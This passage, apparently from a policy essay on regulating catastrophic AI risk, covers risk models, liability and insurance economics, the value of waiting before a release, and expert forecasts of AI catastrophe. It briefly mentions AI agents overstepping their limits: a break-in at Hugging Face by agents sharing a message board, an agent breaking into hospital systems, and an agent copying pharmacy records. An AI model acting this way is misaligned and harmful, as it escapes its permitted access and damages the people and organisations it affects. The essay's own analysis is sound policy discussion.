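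Separating the two steps improves on letting a developer run its tests first and then decide what counts as passing, and it would also make the value judgement public. The statistics are less suited to catastrophic risks. One part of the method uses a standard formula, Hoeffding's inequality, to limit the error in an average. With 95 per cent confidence and a margin of error *t*, it requires about 1.84/*t*² samples, which is about 18,000 for a margin of 1 percentage point and nearly 2 billion billion for a margin of one in a billion.

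Levy and Perl estimate smaller probabilities for individual images by fitting a bell curve to the test results and reading the probability from its far end, where there may be no results. They acknowledge that the results do not always follow such a curve. They also exclude deliberate attacks, so this kind of certificate could suit a braking system or a medical scanner but not a safeguard against misuse.

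Someone answerable to the people at risk should set the risk threshold. Commissioners appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate set the NRC's goals after asking for public comment. Anterola and colleagues derive their thresholds partly from language that the leading developers have already accepted. This makes agreement easier, but it means that the strictness of the rules depends on the companies' existing preferences. An American agency with a mandate from Congress would be more legitimate, although it would still be choosing for people in other countries whom the same model could harm.

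No such agency exists. Anterola and colleagues note that outsiders could already verify their cyber threshold, at least in part, but that no public body could enforce it across companies. They see the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI as one possible way to enforce it.

### Where the comparison with reactors breaks down

The frequency of AI misuse is harder to estimate than the frequency of pump failures in a nuclear plant. An engineer estimating pump failures can draw on data from thousands of similar pumps over several decades. A pump also doesn't change its behaviour when the plant installs a second one, and the plant's design stays much the same for years. None of these conditions holds for AI misuse. Attackers look for the weakest defence, successful ones rarely publish their methods, and many victims keep quiet.

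AI models also change faster than the estimates. Murray and colleagues used two hacking tests in 2025. On one of them, Cybench, the best system they considered completed 55 per cent of the tasks. By July 2026 Anterola and colleagues had rejected Cybench because the best models scored about 93 per cent, which left little room to tell them apart. The nine specialists had spent weeks or months on estimates linked to Cybench, which was nearly useless within a year.

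Some accidents may not fit a tree. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Perrow argued that in a complex system whose parts depend closely on one another, small faults can combine in ways that nobody foresaw, even when each part seems to work. For example, the agents in the Hugging Face break-in shared a message board, so an engineer who assumed that they would fail independently would have badly underestimated the danger.

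Chin recommends methods that examine the whole system for missing controls instead of multiplying the failure rates of its parts. An analyst using one might ask what is supposed to stop an agent from reaching the internet, who would notice if it did, and whether that person could shut the agent down. The answers can show a developer what to fix, though they do not give the probability of an accident.

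Supporters of numerical risk models reasonably reply that a developer that releases an AI model has already judged the risk acceptable. Writing that judgement down as numbers lets other people check it for mistakes in a way that they could not check a statement that the risk is "moderate". In a small test of this, Murray and colleagues secretly altered three of the twelve probabilities they gave a cybersecurity expert to review, and he objected to all three.

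A rough model can also show which safeguard to improve first. In the fault tree, adding a third generator that fails one time in 100 would cut the calculated risk by a factor of 100 if failures were independent, but it would leave the risk from the flood almost unchanged. Moving the existing generators uphill would reduce that risk far more. An engineer could work this out without knowing whether the flood comes every 500 years or every 2,000.

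Rankings can also be wrong. The large share of harm that Anterola and colleagues attribute to unsophisticated crime follows from how they divided the $500 billion, which they describe as a modelling choice. A regulator should trust a ranking only if it holds under reasonable changes to its assumptions.

The nuclear industry does not rely on these probabilities for deliberate attacks. The NRC left sabotage out of its 1986 safety goals because it had no basis for measuring that risk. It specifies the attackers that a plant must be able to defeat, including their numbers, weapons and possible help from an insider, and it sends mock attackers to test the guards. An AI regulator could similarly specify the attackers that a model's safeguards must withstand, for example a small team with some scientific training, a modest budget and three months. The regulator would not need to estimate how often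 such a team will appear. It would have to revise the description as attackers improved, however, and it could still choose one that was too weak, as the mortgage regulator did.

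## Economic theory: when waiting for harm fails

A government could leave safety to the companies and make them pay for any damage, instead of inspecting reactors or testing AI models. Shavell (1984) compared the two approaches in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* and identified four things that decide which works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a suit, and what each system costs to run.

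### Paying afterwards or preventing beforehand

Suppose a factory has a 2 per cent chance each year of an accident that would do $100 million of damage, so its expected damage is $2 million a year. A safety valve costing $500,000 a year would halve that chance and so reduce expected damage by $1 million a year. An owner who has to pay for all the damage will buy the valve, even if no official knows it exists. In the notation of *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008), a company that spends *x* on care has a probability *p*(*x*) of an accident that does harm *h*. The best level of care minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, and a company that pays for both its care and the harm it causes will choose that level.

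The company bears both costs under strict liability, which makes it pay for any harm it causes. Under the more common negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than a court thinks it should have.

A company usually understands its own operations better than an agency does, which is a reason to prefer liability to regulation. AI developers have the logs and the engineers, so they know far more about their models than any official does. But liability also depends on victims knowing they have been harmed. Shavell therefore prefers regulation or taxes where the state must make an effort to discover the harm, as it did with leaded petrol. For a biological attack, the developer knows what its model can do, but intelligence agencies may know more about who would misuse it.

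Companies often escape liability for diffuse harm. The pollutant in the opening example causes 3,000 of about 120 million cancers, so the chance that it caused any one patient's cancer is about 1 in 40,000. American courts generally require a claimant to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the injury, which no patient could do. When companies escape liability for only some of the injuries they cause, courts can compensate by raising damages. If a company pays for one in ten of its injuries, damages of ten times the harm restore its incentive to take care. Raising damages would not work for the pollutant, because no claim would succeed.

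Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, recommends a tax to fill gaps of this kind. The pollutant causes about 43 cancers a year. If all were fatal and each death is valued at $12 million, the tax should raise about $500 million a year, with polluters paying in proportion to their emissions. A similar tax on chatbots would need an estimate of the harm done by an hour of use, which nobody has.

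The cost of suing also protects companies that do a little harm to many people. Shavell cites estimates that the legal system spends a dollar or more for every dollar victims receive. Someone who has lost $50 will not hire a lawyer, even if the company could have prevented the loss for 50 cents. Class actions, in which many victims sue together, help when the losses are similar and easy to prove.

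*Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* argues that cost favours liability for very unlikely events, because courts do nothing until an accident happens while an agency needs a budget every year. This argument is convincing when the possible harm is modest. But if the expected loss is $1 billion a year, an agency that costs the public and the industry $100 million a year is worth having as long as it reduces the risk by more than a tenth.

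Shavell concluded in 1984 that major hazards to health and the environment need direct regulation. Diffuse and catastrophic AI risks both seem to belong in that group, mainly because companies can escape suits over diffuse harms and could not pay for catastrophic ones.

Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* shows that combining liability with regulation is generally better than using either alone. In the model, the regulator knows too little about each company's risk to set the right standard for all of them, and companies may escape suits or be unable to pay damages. Under a combined system, a regulator could require every developer to isolate its tests of hacking agents, and the threat of damages would give a developer with unusually dangerous agents a reason to take further precautions.

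### Europe's new rules on defective products

The European Union has made lawsuits over software easier to win. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly covers software, including AI systems that run on a remote server. The 1985 directive it replaces left it unclear whether software was a product. The revised directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

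Liability is strict, so a claimant has to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A manufacturer is also liable for defects it introduces in an update, and for failing to supply security updates the product needs to remain safe. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and will presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant shows is likely, though the company may rebut that presumption.

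The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, so a family could claim if a defective chatbot caused a teenager's clinical depression. It also covers damage to property, unless the property is used only for work, and the loss of data not used for work at all. It leaves out purely financial losses, breaches of privacy and discrimination, and only individuals can claim. In the earlier example of an agent that copies a pharmacy's records, neither the pharmacy nor the customers whose prescriptions were exposed could recover anything under the directive. Other laws, including the EU's data-protection rules, may help them. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues note in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that the EU abandoned a separate proposal on AI liability early that year. That proposal would have made it easier to sue over some of the losses that the directive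 omits.

A manufacturer can also defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. The defence could matter a good deal for AI, because developers often learn what a model can do only after releasing it.

The 1985 directive let member states cap a manufacturer's total liability for injuries from identical items at €70 million or more. The new directive removes that option but does not require manufacturers to carry insurance, so victims of a very large accident could still win in court and receive little.

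### A company that cannot pay

Suppose an AI system has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of causing a $1 trillion loss. The expected loss is $1 billion a year. A developer with $50 billion in assets can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is only $50 million a year, a twentieth of the total. A catastrophe could cause a loss well above $1 trillion. A million deaths, valued at $12 million each, would come to $12 trillion.

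Economists call a company "judgment-proof" if it cannot pay in full for the harm it might cause. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that such a company may take too little care and may run activities that are not worth the risk. His example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage.

If a safeguard costing $200 million a year would halve the risk of the $1 trillion loss, it would save society $500 million a year but save the developer only $25 million, so the developer would not buy it. Reducing the size of the possible loss from $1 trillion to $100 billion would save society $900 million a year but save the developer nothing, because either loss would bankrupt it. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* makes the same point about a system that kills a million people.

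The negligence rule does somewhat better. If the safeguard costs $40 million, a developer under strict liability still refuses it, because it saves only $25 million. Under negligence, a developer that installs the safeguard owes nothing if disaster follows, so it saves the full $50 million and the safeguard is worth buying. If the safeguard cost $200 million, the developer would refuse it under either rule.

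The negligence rule works only if courts know how much care is enough. Kierans and colleagues point out that American courts judge what care is reasonable and need not accept an industry's usual practice. In 1932 a court held a tugboat's owner liable because the boat had no working radio, even though most tugs had none. Kierans and colleagues argue that courts could use voluntary AI safety standards as evidence of what a careful developer would do.

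Shavell (2008) lists other remedies, including criminal penalties, minimum asset requirements for anyone doing something dangerous, and liability for a richer party with some control over the company, which might be a large investor or a cloud provider. A $1 trillion minimum would be unrealistic, and few investors have assets worth that much.

### Charging for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes that courts add punitive damages when a developer causes a smaller accident related to a possible catastrophe, so that developers pay for the catastrophic risk while they still can. He calls these catastrophic risks "uninsurable", meaning the harm would be too great for any practical award of compensation. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, he explains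 that developers should expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause.

In the example, the expected uninsurable loss is $1 billion a year. Suppose the same system also has a 10 per cent chance each year of a smaller accident, such as an agent breaking into a hospital's computers and doing $10 million of damage. If the court adds $10 billion in punitive damages whenever that happens, the developer expects to pay an extra $1 billion a year. Because the developer can afford the award, it now has a reason to buy the $200 million safeguard, provided the safeguard also makes the smaller accident less likely.

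This works only if smaller accidents are common enough. If they had a 1 per cent chance of occurring each year, the award would have to be $100 billion. The developer has only $50 billion in assets, so the chance must be at least 2 per cent. Weil acknowledges in a post for LawAI, a legal research institute, that liability has trouble with disasters that are unlikely to come with a warning. He adds that one developer cannot sensibly be held liable for provoking its rivals into a race.

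Developers might also prevent the smaller accidents without making a catastrophe less likely, for instance by only blocking their agents from hospital websites. Weil concedes this in a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He would base the damages on how closely the two risks move together. The award should be large if the usual ways of halving hospital break-ins would also halve the risk of catastrophe, but there should be little or no extra award if they would leave that risk unchanged. A court would need good technical evidence to tell the difference.

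American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. The Supreme Court has also indicated that awards of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, but the award in the example is a thousand times the compensation. The court would also need a probability for the catastrophe. If experts' estimates range from one in a million to one in a thousand, the right award could be anywhere from $10 million to $10 billion. Finally, a developer facing a $10 billion penalty for a near miss has a strong reason to hide it. Aviation regulators, by contrast, waive penalties to encourage people to report.

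The proposal best suits near misses like the Hugging Face break-in. Weil's wider plan, described in the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, adds strict liability and insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) rejects the view that private suits should only fill gaps until regulation arrives. That view seems right for a pandemic, which may give no warning, but Weil has a better case on runaway agents, which have already caused several smaller accidents.

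### Making developers insure

Judgment-proof companies have little reason to buy full insurance. In Shavell's 1986 example, someone with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of cover spends 70% of the premium on losses he would never have had to pay. The share would be larger for the AI developer. A fair premium for $1 trillion of cover would be $1 billion a year, of which $950 million would pay for losses beyond the developer's assets. It would buy such a policy only if the law required one.

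Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe how careful their customers are and to weaken it when they cannot. If the insurer can check that the developer has installed the $200 million safeguard, it can cut the premium by $500 million, so the developer will install it. If the insurer cannot check, the premium is the same with or without the safeguard, and the developer loses even the $25 million incentive it had before it was insured, because the insurer would bear the loss.

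In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when insurers' efforts to reduce losses outweigh the carelessness that insurance encourages. Trout works for a company that insures AI, although it did not fund the research. He finds that insurance has the most potential to reduce losses from rare accidents that cost more than $100 million and hurt people who are not customers of the insured company. When a product injures its own buyers, the company that sells it may lose sales, so an insurer has less to add. This makes insurance a poor remedy for much of the diffuse harm that chatbots may do to their users.

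Insurers can also pay for safety research that no single company would fund because its rivals would benefit too. American car insurers, for example, jointly fund an institute that crash-tests vehicles and publishes ratings. Trout also cites economist Judson Boomhower's study of Texas oil and gas producers. After the state began requiring insurance, environmental outcomes improved among small producers, and much of their production moved to larger companies with better records.

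But insurers have also underpriced risks to win customers, and some have helped companies hide information from courts. Trout therefore advises against a broad requirement that any policy could satisfy, and prefers a single specialised insurer that covers only catastrophic risks, ideally one that the leading developers own jointly. A developer could not meet the requirement by insuring itself through a subsidiary. An insurer with only a few customers could study each one closely, and its owners would not want to pay for a reckless rival. But the owners would also share an interest in low premiums and lenient inspections, so somebody outside the industry would have to supervise them.

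Trout limits the argument to accidents, since nobody can insure an attack they intend to carry out. A careless developer whose model helped an attacker might still be liable, and an insurer could in principle cover that liability. Pricing the policy would require the same unknown probability as calculating Weil's damages.

No insurer could pay $1 trillion either, since premiums of $1 billion a year would take a thousand years to add up to that. Partial cover would still help. With $100 billion of cover, the developer would pay a premium of $100 million a year and still risk its own $50 billion, so its expected cost would rise from $50 million to $150 million a year. But the developer may be unable to buy even that much cover, since American nuclear insurers offer only $500 million per site.

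### Caps and public backstops

The nuclear industry faced this problem in the 1950s, when private companies would not build reactors without protection from unlimited claims. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Each operator now buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes up to about $158 million for each of its reactors. Together, the insurance and contributions would provide roughly $16 billion. The operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress has promised to consider what further compensation to provide.

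A large sum is available to victims quickly, and the shared layer gives each operator a reason to care about the others' safety. But Kierans and colleagues point out that a cap on liability does not limit the harm. The Fukushima accident has cost Japan more than 10 trillion yen in compensation, several times the American cap. Japanese law sets no limit on an operator's liability, but the government still had to support the plant's owner to keep the payments going.

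A cap also weakens the incentive to take care. With a $16 billion limit, the developer in the example would have an expected cost of $16 million a year instead of $50 million. The weaker incentive is tolerable in nuclear power because the NRC licenses and inspects every reactor. If Congress gave AI developers a similar cap without a similar regulator, it would weaken an already weak incentive. A fee for the public guarantee, based on each developer's safeguards, could restore some of that incentive.

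### Fat tails

All these calculations use a single number for the possible loss, but real disasters vary in size. The table compares two imaginary hazards that are equally likely to kill 1,000 people in a year. Each tenfold increase in deaths is 100 times less likely with the thin-tailed hazard, but only five times less likely with the fat-tailed one.

| Deaths in one disaster | Thin tail: yearly chance | Expected deaths a year | Fat tail: yearly chance | Expected deaths a year |
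|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 100 | 1 in 10 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1 in 50 | 200 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 1 in 250 | 400 |
| 1 million | 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 1 in 1,250 | 800 |

The thin-tailed hazard totals about 111 deaths a year, and an agency that studied only the smallest disasters would miss few of them. The fat-tailed hazard totals 1,500 deaths a year, more than half of them from a disaster that probably will not happen for centuries. This total also depends on where the table stops. Adding a row for disasters that kill 10 million people would raise it to 3,100, and then adding one for disasters that kill 100 million would raise it to 6,300.

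In 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman examined an extreme case of this problem in climate change. One of the two main assumptions of his "dismal theorem" is that the distribution of outcomes has a fat tail because scientists have limited data. Even if warming followed a bell curve, nobody would know exactly how wide the curve was. Once an analyst allows for the possibility that it is much wider than it looks, extreme outcomes become far more likely than under any single bell curve.

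The other assumption is that an extra dollar becomes more valuable without limit as people approach destitution. Under a common formula, an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much to people whose consumption has fallen to a tenth of today's level, and 10,000 times as much if it has fallen to a hundredth. Suppose the chance of the first outcome is 1 in 100, and each further tenfold fall is ten times less likely. The first outcome then adds 1 to the expected value of a dollar saved for the future, the second adds 10 and the third adds 100, so the sum grows without limit. In Weitzman's model, society should therefore give up almost everything it has today to carry a little more into the worst futures, and cost-benefit analysis gives no usable answer.

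The climate economist William Nordhaus replied that the result depends on these special assumptions. If near-extinction were infinitely bad, society would have to spend without limit to prevent even a tiny chance of an asteroid strike, and nobody thinks it should. When he ran his own climate model with pessimistic assumptions, it produced a catastrophe only if several things went wrong together, including governments failing to act as the danger became clear. The economist Robert Pindyck added that once an analyst puts any ceiling on the value of that extra dollar, a thin-tailed risk can sometimes justify as much spending as a fat-tailed one. Society also faces several possible catastrophes and cannot spend most of its income on each.

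Nordhaus and Pindyck seem right that the infinite result is no guide to policy. Weitzman accepted that a ceiling gives a finite answer, but objected that the answer depends heavily on where the analyst puts the ceiling, which no data can settle. Whether a rule looks worthwhile may depend on whether the analyst uses the second row of the table or the sixth. An agency that assessed AI risks in this way should therefore publish its results for several worst cases. Nordhaus's point about governments responding in time is less reassuring for a fast-spreading pathogen than for a climate that warms over decades.

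### Precaution and its own risks

If cost-benefit analysis cannot settle the matter, a regulator might follow the precautionary principle. Under the mild version that governments adopted at the 1992 Rio Earth Summit, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures where damage could be serious or irreversible. Stronger versions prohibit an activity until its supporters prove it safe.

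The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids everything, including precaution, because precautions carry risks too. After the Fukushima accident, Japan shut down its other reactors and burned more imported fuel, and electricity prices rose. Matthew Neidell and colleagues estimated that people used less heating as a result, and that more than 1,000 died in cold weather because of it. The patients who died waiting for the FDA to approve heart drugs are another example of harm from precaution.

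Sunstein proposes a narrower principle for catastrophes. When nobody can assign probabilities and one option's worst case is far worse than the others', a regulator should consider choosing the option whose worst case is least bad, a rule economists call "maximin". Sunstein would not apply it if the precaution were ruinously expensive or the danger too remote to take seriously.

Maximin gives a clear answer when caution costs only money. If the worst result of releasing a model is a pandemic and the worst result of a six-month delay is $10 billion of lost sales, the developer should wait. But if the same model might help scientists develop a vaccine in time to stop a natural pandemic, both options have a similar worst case, and maximin gives no reason to prefer either. The regulator would then have to judge which worst case is more likely, using the probabilities that the rule was supposed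 to avoid.

AEI makes a related complaint that the EU's AI Act bans some uses, such as software that infers workers' emotions, without weighing what society loses. AEI would let a regulator block a release once "waiting and learning" is no longer prudent. Whether waiting is prudent depends on how much there is to learn and whether damage done in the meantime could be undone.

### When waiting is worth it

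In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that an irreversible decision has a hidden drawback, because it prevents people from acting on what they learn later. Claude Henry reached a similar result in the same year.

Suppose a new model has a 90 per cent chance of being safe, in which case releasing it now would bring $20 billion of benefits. Otherwise it would do $100 billion of damage. The expected value of releasing it now is 0.9 × $20 billion − 0.1 × $100 billion, or $8 billion, so an ordinary cost-benefit test would approve the release.

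Now suppose the developer could spend a year studying the model first, which would reduce the benefits to $18 billion. If the study always revealed whether the model was dangerous, the developer would release it only if it was safe, and the expected value would be 0.9 × $18 billion, or $16.2 billion. The table shows how this result depends on what the study can reveal and whether the damage is reversible.

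| Situation | Release now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| Damage is permanent; the study reveals any danger | $8 billion | $16.2 billion |
| Damage is permanent; the study reveals nothing | $8 billion | $6.2 billion |
| The developer can withdraw the model after $5 billion of damage; the study reveals any danger | $17.5 billion | $16.2 billion |

Waiting is valuable only in the first case, since a pause without useful tests would be a waste. The study does not have to be perfect. If it never raised a false alarm, it would need only an 18 per cent chance of detecting a real danger to justify the year's delay.

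For many diffuse harms, the last row is the better guide. A developer can withdraw a chatbot feature that makes users lonelier, and the only way to measure the effect may be to let some people use it. The developer would then learn more from a gradual release with good monitoring than from a long delay. The case for delaying release is stronger if the injuries are permanent or if measurement is slow. Both were true of leaded petrol, because children did not recover the lost IQ points and researchers needed decades to detect the loss.

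Publishing a model's weights belongs in the first two rows, because nobody can recall the copies. A company that offers the same model only through its own servers can still shut it off, so a regulator could reasonably demand more testing before publication than before a limited release. Delay can also have irreversible effects, if patients die in the meantime or a less careful rival takes the lead.

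The choice also depends on the 10 per cent chance of danger. At 1 per cent, releasing the model now would be worth $18.8 billion and waiting a year for a perfect study $17.8 billion, so the delay would no longer be worthwhile. A regulator would have to rely on experts to estimate the chance of a catastrophe with no precedent.

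## Expert judgement: acting on forecasts instead of recorded harm

An agency with no record of past disasters to draw on can ask experts how likely one is. Their opinions are easy to collect, but experts are often overconfident and may defer to the most senior person in the room. Structured expert elicitation is a set of methods for reducing these problems.

### How to question an expert

One method is to test the experts on questions whose answers the analyst already knows. Suppose an analyst asks an engineer 20 such questions, such as how many pumps of a certain type failed last year. For each one, the engineer gives a range that she is 90 per cent sure contains the answer. About 18 of the ranges should contain the answer. If only nine do, she is overconfident, and the analyst can give her other estimates less weight.

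The experts usually make their estimates separately and explain their reasons. They may then see one another's answers, without names, and revise their own in private.

The analyst also has to decide how to combine the experts' answers. Suppose five experts put the chance of a disaster at 0.01, 0.1, 1, 5 and 30 per cent. The median is 1 per cent, but the average is 7.2 per cent. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the average is the right figure for calculating expected losses, though most of it comes from the 30 per cent estimate. An agency should therefore publish the individual answers as well as the combined figure.

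### EPA's twelve experts

EPA used these methods to estimate deaths from fine particles. It already had large population studies, but their margins of error mainly reflected chance and did not fully account for the possibility that researchers had measured exposure badly or that something else had caused the deaths. Prevented deaths made up 85 to 95 per cent of the dollar benefits in several of the agency's major analyses, so an error in estimating them could greatly change the total.

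EPA's *Expanded Expert Judgment Assessment of the Concentration-Response Relationship* (2006) used interviews with 12 experts, chosen from candidates nominated by other scientists. The agency's contractor interviewed each expert for about eight hours and asked how far cutting fine-particle pollution by one microgram per cubic metre would reduce the adult death rate. Each expert gave a middle estimate and four other values to show how far off it might be, then adjusted them while looking at a graph of the result. The experts later met to discuss the anonymous results without being pressed to agree, and only one changed his numbers.

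Their middle estimates ranged from 0.7 to 1.6 per cent, compared with the little over 1 per cent implied by Harvard's Six Cities study. Ten experts were at least 90 per cent sure that particles cause early death, while the other two put the probability at 70 and 35 per cent. Most gave wider ranges than the margins of error in the main studies, which suggests that the interviews captured doubts not reflected in those margins.

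The 12 answers were less independent than they look, because all the experts relied on the same few studies and the panel included researchers who had led those studies. But EPA used the experts' judgement to describe the uncertainty in data on hundreds of thousands of people, and forecasters of an AI catastrophe have no comparable data.

### Forecasts of an AI catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict events, held a tournament on threats to humanity from June to October 2022. It recruited 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, with prizes for those who succeeded. The table gives their median probabilities for events by 2100, taken from *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and other accounts of the results. A catastrophe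 meant the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people remained.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.1% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts on the two AI questions were AI specialists, and they also disagreed widely among themselves. A quarter of them put the chance of extinction from AI at 12 per cent or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25 per cent or less.

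The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its forecasts are now mainly of historical interest. FRI has since recruited a panel of 339 experts, which it surveys repeatedly. Karger, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

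In the panel's ninth round, described in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts, superforecasters and members of the public again forecast the risk of catastrophe. They estimated how likely it was that a catastrophe would kill more than 10 per cent of the world's population, and how likely such a catastrophe "directly caused by AI" was. They also made forecasts about smaller AI disasters, losses from cybercrime, and when a major government would restrict the release of a model. The word "directly" could matter a good deal to a regulator. If terrorists used a chatbot's advice to start a pandemic, some forecasters would count it as an AI catastrophe and others would blame the terrorists.

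A much larger survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), asked 2,778 researchers in 2023 about a different outcome, human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Each respondent was randomly given one of three versions of the question. The median estimate was 5 per cent for future AI advances causing this outcome, 5 per cent for their causing it within 100 years, and 10 per cent for it resulting from people's inability to control AI.

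AI Impacts, which ran the survey, presents the different versions of the question in its *FAQ* as a check on whether the answers are robust. The answers fail this check in one respect. Respondents gave a higher probability to extinction from loss of control than to extinction from AI in general, which is impossible because the first is only one form of the second. They were probably reacting to the wording, which suggests that few of them had a settled estimate.

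The survey may also have attracted people who were already worried. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that about 20,000 researchers were invited, so roughly one in seven took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined because he thought many of the questions assumed an "AI-doomer" point of view. Who is asked can change the result even more. In February 2026, the median estimate among 59 people attending a summit on existential risk was a 25 per cent chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

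### Capability is a separate question

Forecasts of AI capabilities are easier to check than forecasts of harm, and the two need not move together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports predictions of when a model would succeed 80 per cent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median expert predicted 2030 and the median superforecaster predicted 2028. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had been much less worried than experts about catastrophe. The panel and the tournament did not have the same participants, but the comparison shows that somebody can expect rapid progress without expecting disaster, so a regulator should not treat an early date for a capability as a high probability of harm.

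Careless reporting can also present one kind of forecast as another. FRI asked its panel what share of members would later choose each of several descriptions of AI progress, and at first reported the answers as the probabilities that those descriptions would come true. Under that reading, if every member were certain that 30 per cent of the panel would call progress "rapid", the reported probability of rapid progress would be 30 per cent, even though every member was certain that most of the panel would not choose that description. FRI corrected the error after readers objected, according to the discussion under Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

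### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should disregard forecasts of human extinction from AI. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but extinction caused by AI has no similar events to draw on. Forecasters have used animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution as comparisons, but neither shows whether people could control a superintelligent machine.

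A good theory can sometimes replace past examples. Nobody has seen an asteroid destroy civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, and physics relates an asteroid's size to the damage it does. AI has no tested theory of this kind, because the outcome depends on future inventions and on how governments respond to them. The blogger titotal adds in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend in deaths from today's AI would probably imply a tiny risk of extinction, but would be weak evidence about the future systems that worry people.

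Track records are little help in judging how well forecasters estimate the probability of very unlikely events. Narayanan and Kapoor compare a perfect forecaster with one who never gives a probability below 1 per cent, even for events with a true probability of one in a million. The second forecaster scores slightly worse, but only on very unlikely events, and ordinary variation in their scores hides the difference. If the two answer different questions, covering all kinds of events, telling them apart would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

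Those totals depend heavily on the setup. Suppose researchers instead ask only about rare events, and a forecaster gives each of 300 independent events a 1 per cent chance. If none happens, he has probably been overestimating, because there would be only about a 5 per cent chance of that result if he were right. Researchers could therefore detect a general habit of exaggerating small risks, but they could not show that someone who forecasts rare floods or coups well can also forecast the end of humanity well.

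FRI published the first accuracy results from the 2022 tournament in September 2025. Superforecasters and experts had done about equally well on short-term questions, and both had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given an AI system a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6 per cent. This happened in July 2025. The result should somewhat reduce confidence in the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk, but it tests their understanding of capability, not of harm.

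More debate may not narrow the disagreement much. The Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up study, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, brought together sceptical and worried forecasters whose estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 differed by roughly 20 percentage points. It looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might change their minds. The best one would be expected to narrow the gap by about 1 percentage point.

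Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that help across a range of risk estimates and are worthwhile even if the risk of extinction is negligible. In later work they call this approach resilience, which means making society better able to withstand and recover from misuse and accidents. Faster repair of hospital software and checks on orders for synthetic DNA would qualify. They oppose restrictions on AI development because they think a democratic government should not limit people's freedom based on a probability it cannot justify to them.

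### A decision without a number

A government that refuses to estimate the probability of a disaster must still decide whether to take precautions, and its decision implies a limit on that probability. Suppose a precaution costs $10 billion and would halve the chance of a $10 trillion loss. The precaution is worth its cost if the chance of the loss is above 0.2 per cent, because half of 0.2 per cent of $10 trillion is $10 billion. A government that weighs only these expected costs and rejects the precaution is acting as if the chance were lower. If it has no reason to believe that, its decision is no better justified than the forecast it refused to use.

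This reply works best if the government first works out the probability at which its decision would change, then checks whether credible estimates fall above or below it, as a risk researcher proposes in a comment on the cognitive scientist Marcus's newsletter. If the loss were the tournament's AI catastrophe, the median estimates of both experts (12 per cent) and superforecasters (2.1 per cent) would justify the $10 billion precaution. If the precaution cost $250 billion, the threshold would be 5 per cent, and only the experts' estimate would justify it. The government would then need better evidence or a cheaper precaution.

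The economist Talbot Page drew a similar conclusion about standards of proof in 1978. If *p* is the probability that a danger is real, *M* is the loss from missing it and *F* is the loss from a false alarm, a regulator should act when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*. If missing the danger would cause 99 times as much loss as a false alarm, the regulator should act at any probability above 1 per cent. The National Academies summarise Page's view as being that a reasonable doubt about safety could be enough to justify acting on such lopsided risks. The FTC's requirement that harm be "likely" is far stricter.

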